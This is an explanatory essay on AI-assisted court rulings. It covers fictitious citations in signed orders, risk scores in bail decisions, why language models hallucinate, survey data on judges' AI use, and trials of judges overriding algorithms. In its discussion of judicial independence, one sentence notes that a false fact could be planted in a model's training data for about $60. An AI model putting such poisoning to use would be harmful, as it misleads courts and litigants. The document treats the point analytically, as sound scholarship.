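# Judicial review of AI-assisted court rulings and the judge's duty to catch algorithmic error

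## What an AI-assisted ruling is and how errors enter it

In most court systems judges must give reasons for their decisions, and in common-law countries such as the United States those reasons rest largely on earlier cases, which the judge cites. Some judges, lawyers and litigants now use artificial intelligence to prepare these reasons and citations, and the software's errors have begun to appear in signed rulings. An early example comes from the state of Georgia, where a husband obtained a divorce in 2022 after giving notice by publication instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, who had moved to Texas. She asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025), writing for the Court of Appeals of Georgia, cancelled the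 order and sent the case back for a new hearing.

An AI-assisted ruling is a court decision whose text, reasons or factual basis came partly from an AI system or a statistical tool, even if someone other than the judge used it. In the Georgia divorce, the husband's lawyer appeared to have written the order, which cited the same two fictitious cases as one of her earlier filings. It is also not always certain that AI was involved. Watkins expressly made no finding on who or what had put the cases into the order, but inferred from the pattern of the lawyer's filings that she had probably used generative AI, meaning software such as ChatGPT that writes text in response to a request.

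### Trial courts, appeals and "judicial review"

A trial court hears the witnesses, decides what happened, applies the law and issues a ruling, which the losing party can usually appeal. In the United States, appellate judges work from the trial court's record (the filings, exhibits and transcript) and decide whether the lower court made a mistake that matters. They do not normally take new evidence, so the Georgia court could see that the two cases were fictitious but could not investigate how they got into the ruling. In much of continental Europe, a first appeal can also reopen the facts.

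How closely appellate judges examine a ruling depends on the standard of review, which is how much they must defer to the lower court. They defer little or not at all on pure questions of law, and a good deal on findings of fact and judgment calls. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a case cited in the order does not exist, but a wrong risk score or a mistranslated answer is harder to catch on appeal because it is part of the facts, on which appellate judges defer most.

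"Judicial review" can mean a higher court's review of a lower court's ruling, as in the Georgia appeal. It can also mean a court's review of what a public body has done, such as a ministry's refusal of a visa or, in the United States, a legislature's enactment of a statute. An AI-assisted ruling calls for the first kind of review. If a welfare agency uses an algorithm to stop someone's payments, a challenge leads to the second kind, in which the court reviews the agency's use of AI rather than another court's.

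### Four routes into a ruling

Errors enter a ruling most directly through the judge's own office, known as chambers, where law clerks do much of the research and drafting. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes two instances. A state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two nonexistent cases. In Mississippi, a federal judge issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that preserves the existing situation, against a state law on teaching diversity in public schools. A clerk had used generative AI on the draft, which cited a nonexistent appellate decision, misnamed parties, and included made-up excerpts from the statute and declarations by fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical. On 22 October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v.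 Fitch*, the federal appeals court for the region took the case away from him.

Errors can also enter through a party's brief or proposed order, which is a draft ruling that one side's lawyer writes for the judge to sign. Judges in many state courts commonly rely on such drafts, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) pointed out. The post, on a blog written mostly by law professors, said its writer had never before seen a court note that a judge had included a hallucinated case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) recounts *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a dispute over visits to a family dog. One side's lawyer introduced the fake cases, the other side's lawyer unknowingly copied them into the proposed order, and the judge did not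 catch them either. Berman's *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake* (2026) reports a similar order in Georgia, drafted by the plaintiffs' attorney, from *Henry County Schools v. Grant* in June 2026. Georgia's highest court encountered the problem in a murder case, *Payne v. State*.

Courts receive many faulty filings. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 cases with hallucinated material by October 2026, more than half of them (1,264) from that year. The total does not show how many of the errors ended up in a ruling, since opponents and clerks catch many of them when they look up the citations.

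A risk score enters a ruling differently, because the judge receives it openly. In many American courts, a statistical tool uses facts such as age, earlier arrests and missed hearings to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. The judge reads the estimate before deciding on bail or sentence. The score seldom formally decides the outcome, so its influence depends on how the judge treats it. People tend to accept a machine's output, which psychologists call automation bias.

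The remaining route for error is machine-made material that the court receives as evidence or as part of its record: an automatic transcript or translation, a computer reconstruction of an accident, a sharpened video, or a deepfake (a fabricated recording of a real person). *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) notes that New York's court administrators class translation and transcription software as less sensitive than legal drafting tools. That seems right for the risk of invented law, but a mistranslated answer becomes testimony, and a judge who writes the whole ruling unaided and cites only real cases can still decide on wrong facts.

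### Why the tools err

Invented sources result from how developers build language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns in an enormous body of text. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern lets them work out a person's birthday. When the researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

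They also prove a lower limit on such errors. Suppose someone uses the model as a classifier that sorts plausible statements into valid and invalid ones, on a test set made up half of each. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of invalid ones) − δ

where the error rate is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, a quantity the researchers argue is small after pretraining. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is small too. If the model can do no better than a coin toss at telling true birthdays from false ones, the misclassification rate is one half, and nearly every birthday it generates will be wrong. A related result concerns rare facts: if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, one should expect the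 model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, so models do not inevitably invent answers. The second stage, in which developers refine the model, could in principle teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

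Legal citations seem very similar to birthdays in this respect, though the paper does not discuss them. Their format is regular and easy to reproduce, but the volume and page for a given pair of names are arbitrary. The citation for *Fleming v. Floyd*, one of the fictitious cases in the Georgia divorce, included a year and references to two series of law reports.

Legal research products search a database of real cases first and write from what they find, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Commit or Abstain?* cites tests in which such products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries and general-purpose models on at least 58%. Those tests used earlier software, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in hallucination rates across successive GPT models. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since superseded, invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release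 of mid-2024.

The exact percentages are open to some doubt, because researchers usually count a citation as fake when they cannot find it in a reference database. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) tested the same machine-written text against two versions of one national registry, compiled ten weeks apart. The measured rate of fake citations dropped from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four systems changed. A judge or clerk who searches an incomplete database may likewise mistake a real authority for an invented one.

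Risk scores also go wrong because they apply a group's average to each person in it. Suppose a tool assigns 1,000 defendants a 30% risk of reoffending, and 300 of them reoffend. The tool was right on average, but the judge cannot tell from the score which defendants will reoffend. Detaining all 1,000 would mean detaining 700 who would not have reoffended. The average can also conceal differences between groups. If 100 of 500 defendants from one district reoffend and 200 of 500 from another, the rates are 20% and 40%, so a score of 30% is too high for the first district and too low for the second. The score also reflects only the facts entered into the tool. If those are age and criminal record, a defendant's score stays the same even after a stroke leaves him unable to walk.

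### Kinds of error

The easiest error to catch is a citation to a case that doesn't exist. A false quotation is a little harder to find, since the case may be real and only the words invented. A misdescribed real case is harder still. Of the 15 citations in the husband's brief in the Georgia appeal, seven were to fictitious cases and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the point. A federal judge in Colorado encountered more deceptive errors on 30 September 2026, in *Miller v. Colorado Department of Revenue*. Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) reports that some of the citations filed by a litigant without a lawyer named the wrong court, while others identified the case correctly but misstated what it decided, in one instance giving the opposite of the actual outcome. Finding those misstatements required reading the opinion, because a search for the case name would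 have turned up nothing wrong.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) goes further and proposes judging each legal claim by whether the cited authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date and stage of the case. A dissenting opinion and a controlling statute may both be real and accurately quoted, but only the statute binds the court. On this view, citing a repealed version of a law is the same sort of failure as citing an invented one. This test fits a judge's needs better than counting fake citations, but it is much harder to automate.

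AI can also invent facts. The clearest example so far comes from a party's brief, not a ruling. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* reports that a New Mexico defence lawyer gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". His brief contained testimony from police witnesses who did not exist. The state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000 in September 2026. A reader must compare the text with the trial record to find this kind of error, because no legal database would reveal it.

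All of these are errors of commission, which anyone who checks the output can see. Williams contrasts them with errors of omission, such as the tool leaving out a controlling precedent or a material fact. The output does not show that anything is missing, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work.

With statistical tools, the score itself may be biased, meaning that it systematically overstates the risk for one group, or unvalidated, meaning that nobody has tested it on the population the court deals with. But a result can also be unjust when the data are accurate and the formula works as designed. Suppose a bail tool adds points for missed hearings and recommends detaining a defendant who missed two because he was in hospital. Checking the output against its sources will not help him, since the two agree, so he needs a judge who is willing to override the recommendation.

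### How many judges use AI

The best figures on AI use come from the American federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) listed 1,738 active judges and drew a stratified random sample of 502, sampling each type of judge separately at the same rate of about 29%. They received 112 replies between 2 and 19 December 2025.

| Type of judge | Sampled | Replied | Response rate | Use AI daily or weekly | Never use it |
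|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 33.7% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 18.1% | 21.9% | 37.5% |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23.6% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| Appeals | 51 | 6 | 11.8% | too few replies | too few replies |
| All | 502 | 112 | 22.3% | 22.4% | 38.4% |

Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed tools in their work, most of them monthly or less. Westlaw's AI research features were the most used, at 38.4%, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. The most common task was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and two (1.8%) said they used it to make decisions.

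Judges set widely different rules for their staff's use of AI. Of the judges surveyed, 7.4% permitted and encouraged it, 25.9% permitted it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, 20.4% formally prohibited it and 24.1% had no official policy. Judges used these labels loosely. Some who "prohibited" AI let clerks use it for research on Westlaw, and some who encouraged it forbade it for drafting. Several did not know whether their staff used it. Court administrators had offered no training to 45.5% of judges, and another 15.7% were unsure whether any had been offered.

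Jaitley and colleagues estimate AI use among 1,738 judges from 112 replies, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Linna, in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, calls the random sample a good foundation for extrapolating. However, the margin covers only chance differences between the sample and the full group. It assumes that the 390 judges who did not reply resemble those who did, and they may not. Enthusiasts may have been keener to reply, or users more reluctant to admit using AI. If none of the judges who did not reply used AI, the share of users in the whole sample would be about 14%, and if all of them did, about 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows that the estimate depends heavily on the assumption. Some answers were also inconsistent. Fifteen judges said that they did not use AI in their work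 after reporting, a few questions earlier, that they used one of the tools, three of them weekly.

AI use in federal chambers is probably common but mostly occasional, and the 61.6% figure is best read as a rough estimate. The survey does not cover state courts, where most American judges sit and where the faulty orders from Georgia, California and Oklahoma were all issued.

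## Whether judges should be the filter against AI error

A judge signs every ruling, and so has the last chance to catch an AI error before it binds anyone. Lawyers, software companies and court administrators could also catch errors, and are better placed to catch some of them, so having the last chance does not by itself make this the judge's job. The case for giving judges the duty anyway draws on rules about judging that are older than generative AI.

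### The grounds of the duty

Judges may not hand their decisions over to someone else. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), a trial judge with a crowded calendar sent two complicated antitrust cases to a master, a practising lawyer who would hear the evidence and report back. The United States Supreme Court held that he could not do this, and nearly accused him of abdicating his role. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has since taken a similar position on AI. Legal Tech Monitor (2026) quotes a footnote by Judge Edith Jones, who borrowed a senator's words to say that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

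Judges have long let law clerks write first drafts, so this rule can hardly forbid a draft just because AI wrote it. But the judge must work through each disputed question and be willing to reach a different answer from the draft's, because signing a draft on the strength of its fluency in effect lets the software decide.

Parties are also entitled to the judge's own reasons. The European Court of Human Rights treats a reasoned judgment as part of the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. But a judge can give those reasons in someone else's words. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the trial judge had written only 47 of 368 paragraphs mainly in his own words and had copied the rest from the plaintiffs' submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to set the judgment aside for that, because the copying alone did not show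 that he had failed to think about the issues. By the same logic, a judge can adopt AI-written reasons after considering them and finding them persuasive. A reason that rests on a fictitious case fails this test, because a judge who had tried to read the case would have found that it did not exist.

The right to be heard gives parties a chance to answer whatever may influence the court. In *Krčmář v. Czech Republic* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found a breach because the Czech Constitutional Court had relied on documents it had obtained itself and never shown to the parties. A chatbot's answer can raise the same problem. Greenberg Traurig describes *Ross v. United States*, an animal-cruelty appeal in Washington, D.C., in which a dissenting judge asked ChatGPT whether it was harmful to leave a dog in a car for an hour and 20 minutes in 98-degree weather. ChatGPT answered that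 it was, and the majority responded with a ChatGPT query of its own. A defendant who first reads such an exchange in the published opinion cannot offer evidence against it.

In an August 2025 published conversation with Rapoport, Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge in Missouri, warns that AI may tempt judges to rely on outside information that the parties cannot rebut. The right to be heard therefore requires a judge to show the parties the AI output and let them respond, or leave it out of the decision. Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots what "landscaping" means in a 2024 insurance case, and Norton considers it important that their answers did not decide the appeal.

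The tribunal must also be independent, which usually means free of pressure from governments and litigants. Outsiders might influence a language model's output long before the case begins. A speaker at a Harvard Law School event cited a paper by Google researchers to argue that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60. That is a reason not to treat a model as a neutral reference work, though planting a false fact is far from fixing a verdict.

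The remaining ground is the codes of judicial conduct. Most American states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's Model Code, which requires judges to be competent and diligent (Rule 2.5) and to hold their staff to the same standards (Rule 2.12). It also forbids judges to investigate facts independently, and lets them take an outside expert's written advice on the law only if they give the parties notice and a chance to respond (Rule 2.9). Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"?*, argues that several provisions of the code apply to generative AI even if a state's ethics body hasn't said so. He adds that a judge's duty to be competent in technology is still "in its infancy", unlike a lawyer's, and as of spring 2025 he could find only two judicial ethics opinions on AI. The duties of competence and supervision seem to require a judge to know at least what sort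 of mistakes a tool makes and whether anyone in chambers is using it. Several federal judges in the December 2025 survey did not know whether anyone in their chambers was using AI.

Competence, as a ground for the judge's duty to catch errors, is mainly about accuracy. The other grounds apply even when the output is correct, because a party whose judge signed an accurate draft without reading it has still not had a judge decide the case. Evidence that a tool makes fewer mistakes than judges therefore weakens only part of the argument for the duty.

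### Wrong output and unjust output

A clerk, an opposing party or a piece of software can often catch an erroneous output by comparing it with its source. That comparison does not detect an unjust output, such as a bail recommendation against a defendant who missed two hearings because he was in hospital, and only the judge has the authority to refuse it.

That authority is limited. Judges can override a bail recommendation because the law leaves the decision to them, but they usually have to apply a statute or binding precedent even if they disagree with it. Norton says that if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". She might add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the appeals court to reconsider. The duty to refuse an unjust output therefore extends only as far as the judge's discretion. Judges often have wide discretion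 in bail and sentencing, but can have none where a statute fixes the result.

### Human judges and GPT on the same cases

It is unclear whether judges use this discretion well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), who ran that experiment for *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, adapted the appeal from a real war-crimes case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and gave each judge 55 minutes. They varied whether legally irrelevant details made the defendant appear sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether a rather weak precedent supported the lower court's decision or went against it. About eight judges received each of the four resulting versions.

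The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's traits. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) reports that 91 students from elite American law schools, by contrast, followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was.

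GPT-4o behaved like the students. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. Their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), which a chatbot drafted and they lightly edited, says none of this worked. Even when GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant.

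Posner and Saran think the result counts in the judges' favour. They argue that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also argue that, since GPT-4o decided as students do, anyone who prefers its decisions must think students are better judges than professionals. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked his audience "Would you want law students to be judges?" when he lectured on the experiments in April 2026.

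The other reading is that the judges let something sway them that should not have counted. A Washington Post column excerpted by the University of Chicago Law School says the result shows either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or their "superior wisdom". An unsympathetic defendant with the same legal argument had a worse chance of winning, and he could not have learned why from the judges' written reasons. The comparison with students does not settle much either, because years on the bench may well make someone better at running a hearing or weighing testimony without making them any better at ignoring whether a defendant is likeable.

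The first reading seems weaker because the written reasons do not mention preventing an injustice, and a judge who departed from a rule for that purpose could say so. Posner offers a partial answer. He uses the term "official story" for the convention that judges justify their decisions in legal terms, whatever their actual motives. If he is right, we would expect wise and biased judges alike to leave those motives out of their written reasons.

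A second pair of experiments complicates matters. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed a car accident. Judges assigned to Wyoming had a fixed rule that pointed to the state where the accident happened, while those assigned to South Dakota had a looser standard that, on the researchers' analysis, pointed to the state where both parties lived. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with GPT-5. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on their study, GPT-5 applied the legally correct law every time and the judges did so 52% of the time.

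Sympathy for a party had no measurable effect on the judges this time, so it does not explain their departures from the law. Posner and Saran suggest that judges applying a loose standard may have used their discretion to avoid a result they thought wrong. That is possible, but the judges also made mistakes under the fixed rule. The French report *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* also describes a design flaw, which Klerman and Spamann acknowledge. The rule and the standard pointed to different states' laws, so a judge who preferred one of those laws would appear to follow instructions better in one state than in the other. Not all language models follow rules perfectly, either. Computertrends gives scores of 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 50% for GPT-4.1, which is no better than the judges.

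In all these experiments, judges and models decided separately, and no judge reviewed a model's output. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal risk scores, distinguish whether a tool outperforms judges from whether it improves their decisions when they receive it as advice, because a tool can do the first without the second. The experiments do support asking judges to give reasons whenever they override a tool. A higher court could then tell, at least sometimes, whether the judge was preventing an injustice or indulging a preference, though the war-crimes study suggests that it could not always tell.

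### Objections

In adversarial systems such as the American one, each side is responsible for finding the other's errors. The opponent knows the case and has a strong incentive to look, while a judge who searches one side's brief for errors starts to resemble the other side's lawyer. The US Supreme Court enforced this division of labour in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020) by setting aside an appeals court's ruling because the judges had rebuilt the case around a question neither side had raised. The system can work well for fake citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the New York case that made them notorious, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases their opponent had cited. Browning quotes the judge's remark that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role".

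This principle governs which issues a court takes up, however. Once an issue is before it, the court may work out the law for itself, as the Supreme Court held in *Kamen v. Kemper Financial Services* (1991). That must include checking whether a case exists. Opponents also miss fake cases. In the California dispute over the dog, the other side's lawyer copied the fake cases into the proposed order. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court itself discovered that one of the two cases in a reply brief did not exist. A reply brief is normally the last one filed, so the opponent has no later brief in which to point out a fake case. And if the error starts in the judge's chambers, the parties see it only when the ruling comes out.

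Civil-law countries, such as France and Germany, start from the maxim *iura novit curia*, "the court knows the law". The parties supply the facts and the court is responsible for finding the law, so a judge who relies on a statute that does not exist cannot blame counsel. In France, though, Article 16 of the Code of Civil Procedure bars judges from relying on a legal ground they raised themselves without first inviting the parties to comment.

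The adversarial objection therefore has little force against judges checking the law, but it limits what they can do about facts. An American judge who suspects that a transcript is wrong can compare it with the recording in evidence or ask the parties to explain, but cannot interview the witness outside court.

Judges also make mistakes, and a filter can remove correct output. Suppose that a tool's recommendation is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases, and that the judge overturns a proportion *c* of the wrong recommendations and a proportion *f* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

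c × e > f × (1 − e)

If the tool is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, it makes 100 errors. A judge who catches half of them removes 50. If the same judge also overturns a tenth of the 900 correct recommendations, that adds 90 new errors, and the total rises to 140. To reduce the total, the judge would have to overturn fewer than about 5.6% of the correct recommendations. That limit falls as the tool becomes more accurate.

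Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain why the balance could go either way. Judges can consider relevant facts that the tool never receives, such as remorse, but irrelevant ones, such as their own fatigue, can also affect them. Judges also disagree with each other. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases with those of 123 retired judges, and found that the models' sentences varied much less. Low variation does not make a sentence right, and the study had to measure accuracy against the judges' own average.

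This objection is weak for citations. Someone who looks up a real case will nearly always find it, so *f* is close to zero unless the database is incomplete. For risk scores, the objection could defeat the argument from accuracy if good studies showed that judges' overrides of a particular tool usually made decisions worse. The rule against delegation would still require the judge to decide, but the judge could reasonably give the score great weight. Current evidence does not show that overrides usually make decisions worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that judges often override risk tools, and that there is little research on when this helps.

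The judge may also take the blame for a system that someone else controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the occupants. For example, a judge might receive a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose developer publishes little about how it works. Administrators bought the tool, nobody trained the judge to use it, and the docket allows only a few minutes per defendant. If the score is wrong, the judge who signed the order may be blamed, while the vendor and the administrators may escape attention.

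This objection seems right about blame. A judge should answer for what a careful judge could have found out with the information and time available, which covers a missing case but not a hidden flaw in a formula. The objection also means that courts must provide documentation and training and leave judges free to disregard the tool. Where a court cannot do this, the objection would defeat the judge's duty for that tool, because nobody can filter what they cannot examine or refuse. The sensible response would then be to stop using the tool, since keeping it while relieving the judge of the duty would leave the defendant with no filter against its errors.

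*Promises and Perils* (Choe-Groves and Johns, 2025), by a federal judge and her law clerk, gives a "constantly increasing caseload" as one reason for courts to adopt AI, but checking for errors can use up the time that the software saves. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri appeal, only two of the 24 case citations in one brief were genuine. Even at ten minutes each, a judge would need four hours to check them all.

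A crowded docket did not excuse the judge in *La Buy*, and it should not excuse signing an unread draft. If a court chooses to use AI, checking the output is part of the work, and a tool that saves less time than it takes to check is not worth using. The court has less control over what litigants file, but it can make them do some of the checking, as the judge in *Mata* did when he ordered the plaintiff's lawyers to produce the cases. A judge also needs to check only what the ruling relies on, because an invented case in an unused part of a brief will rarely affect the outcome. A duty to verify every line of every filing would be unworkable, so workload does limit how much a judge must check.

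### Other filters

The most obvious alternative is to put the duty on lawyers, who produce many of the errors and can check a citation before filing it. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas began requiring everyone who filed in his court to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. Browning counts more than sixty judges who followed with orders of their own, which differ so much that he calls them a "patchwork". Critics consider the orders unnecessary because Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already allows judges to punish lawyers for baseless filings.

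Punishment has not solved the problem so far. More than half of the known cases date from 2026, three years after *Mata*, although nobody knows how many there would have been without punishment. It is also a poor fit for people without lawyers. The appellant in *Kruse*, who represented himself, said he had paid an online "consultant" less than one percent of what a lawyer would have cost. Lawyers' duties also do not cover a draft that a clerk produced in chambers.

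Certification means that an expert body tests a tool before courts use it. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) proposes something close to this, a secure test environment under the judiciary's control where courts could try the most advanced models. Testing catches some errors much better than a judge can. A judge who sees one defendant at a time has almost no chance of noticing that a tool overstates the risk for a whole district, whereas a tester with thousands of records can measure it. But a certificate describes average performance, so a research tool that invents one citation in a hundred might pass, and the judge who receives the invented citation gets no warning. The certificate may also go out of date whenever the developer changes the model.

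Courts could instead employ specialist reviewers, such as statisticians for risk scores or librarians for citations, who would have the skills and time that most judges lack. But their advice would create some of the same problems as the AI output. The parties would need a chance to respond to it, and a judge who always accepted the statistician's view would still be delegating the decision.

Automatic citation checks are the cheapest option, and a court could run them on every brief and draft ruling. They catch invented cases but not real ones that a brief misdescribes. Here too, automation bias may arise, if judges come to treat a clean report as proof that the law is stated correctly.

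Courts could reasonably use all of these, and each would leave the judge fewer errors to find. But only the judge can release the defendant who was in hospital.

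## How well judges catch algorithmic error

Most of what researchers know about judges and machine advice comes from studies of criminal risk scores in American courts. A score is easier to study than a legal opinion because researchers can check it against later events, such as whether the defendant returned to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in a March 2026 review that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

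Judges who receive these scores have many errors to catch. The review cites an earlier survey of six bail tools. Given one defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend and another who did not, the tools gave the first a higher score 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 50% for random guessing.

It is much harder to find out how many of those errors a judge catches. A defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing, so nobody learns whether it was necessary to detain him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. They cannot assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, because the judge may have detained him for a reason the record does not show.

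### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first field trial to give judges risk scores at random took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Shortly after each arrest, a court commissioner decided whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) used the person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flagged a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula turned the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that clerks gave the commissioner a printout of the assessment only if the case number ended in an even digit.

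An early analysis of 1,891 cases found that giving commissioners printouts of the scores had little overall effect. Commissioners released 705 people on a signature in each half of the trial. Of these, 202 went on to new criminal activity in the half with printouts and 211 in the half without. The analysis also found weak evidence that the scores made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for risky men.

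Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the early cases to test whether the printout made decisions more accurate. They counted a decision as wrong if the commissioner demanded cash from someone who would have behaved if released on a signature, or released someone on a signature who then misbehaved. Random assignment lets them avoid the selective labels problem. Both halves should contain about the same share of people who would misbehave if released on a signature, so if fewer people do so in one half, the commissioners there must have demanded cash from more of those who would have. The researchers can therefore estimate the difference in error rates between the halves, but not the error rate in either.

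Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference, either overall or for women, men, white or non-white defendants. The commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when they had not seen it and in about 75% when they had, so they were not ignoring the printout. But they often overrode it. When they knew the tool had recommended cash bail, they still released the person on a signature in 162 of 335 cases. The researchers also found no clear sign that seeing a recommendation helped commissioners override it in the right cases.

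*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results after a two-year follow-up. Commissioners had moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, they released 45% on a signature with the printout and 58% without it. But 28% of defendants in the printout group were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group, and the scores did not change missed hearings, days in jail or racial disparities.

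Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have predicted risk poorly in that county, since the rate of missed hearings rose only slightly with the score. The type of bail may also have mattered little. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on whether the commissioner demanded cash. If so, even perfect advice could hardly have changed the outcomes, and the trial provides limited evidence of how well commissioners spot bad scores. The trial also covered only one county, and the same officials decided cases with and without printouts, so habits formed in one group of cases may have affected their decisions in the other.

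### Judges who override the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measure judges' skill more directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied bail decisions made from October 2016 onwards in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a risk tool, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants. The researchers compare her with an algorithm that releases the 80 with the lowest scores, and ask which group has fewer missed hearings and new arrests. Using the same release rate keeps a judge from looking unskilled merely because she is lenient. The judge detained some defendants whom the algorithm would have released, so the researchers cannot observe how those defendants would have behaved if released. Because the city assigns cases to judges almost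 at random, the researchers can estimate this from the records of other judges, particularly lenient ones.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin to decide which recommendations to override. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

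In a survey, the skilled judges rated mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford as more important than the unskilled judges did, while the unskilled judges put more importance on demographic factors such as race. The unskilled judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The two groups were similar in experience, politics and demographics, but the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

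According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the sample had only 62 judges, so the successful 10% is about six people in one city. The results also depend on estimates for defendants whom the judges detained, although the results held up under several other estimation methods.

In Wisconsin, by contrast, the commissioners seemed to do better than the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary demands for cash. They found the same for Llama 3, a 2024 language model that newer ones have since overtaken. But the PSA recommended cash in 36% of cases, while the commissioners demanded it in about 25%. A stricter cut-off produces more unnecessary bail even if the tool ranks people just as well, so the comparison doesn't separate skill at prediction from a preference for leniency. The result also depends on how the two kinds of error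 are weighed. For missed hearings, the commissioners clearly did better only if an unnecessary demand for cash counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release.

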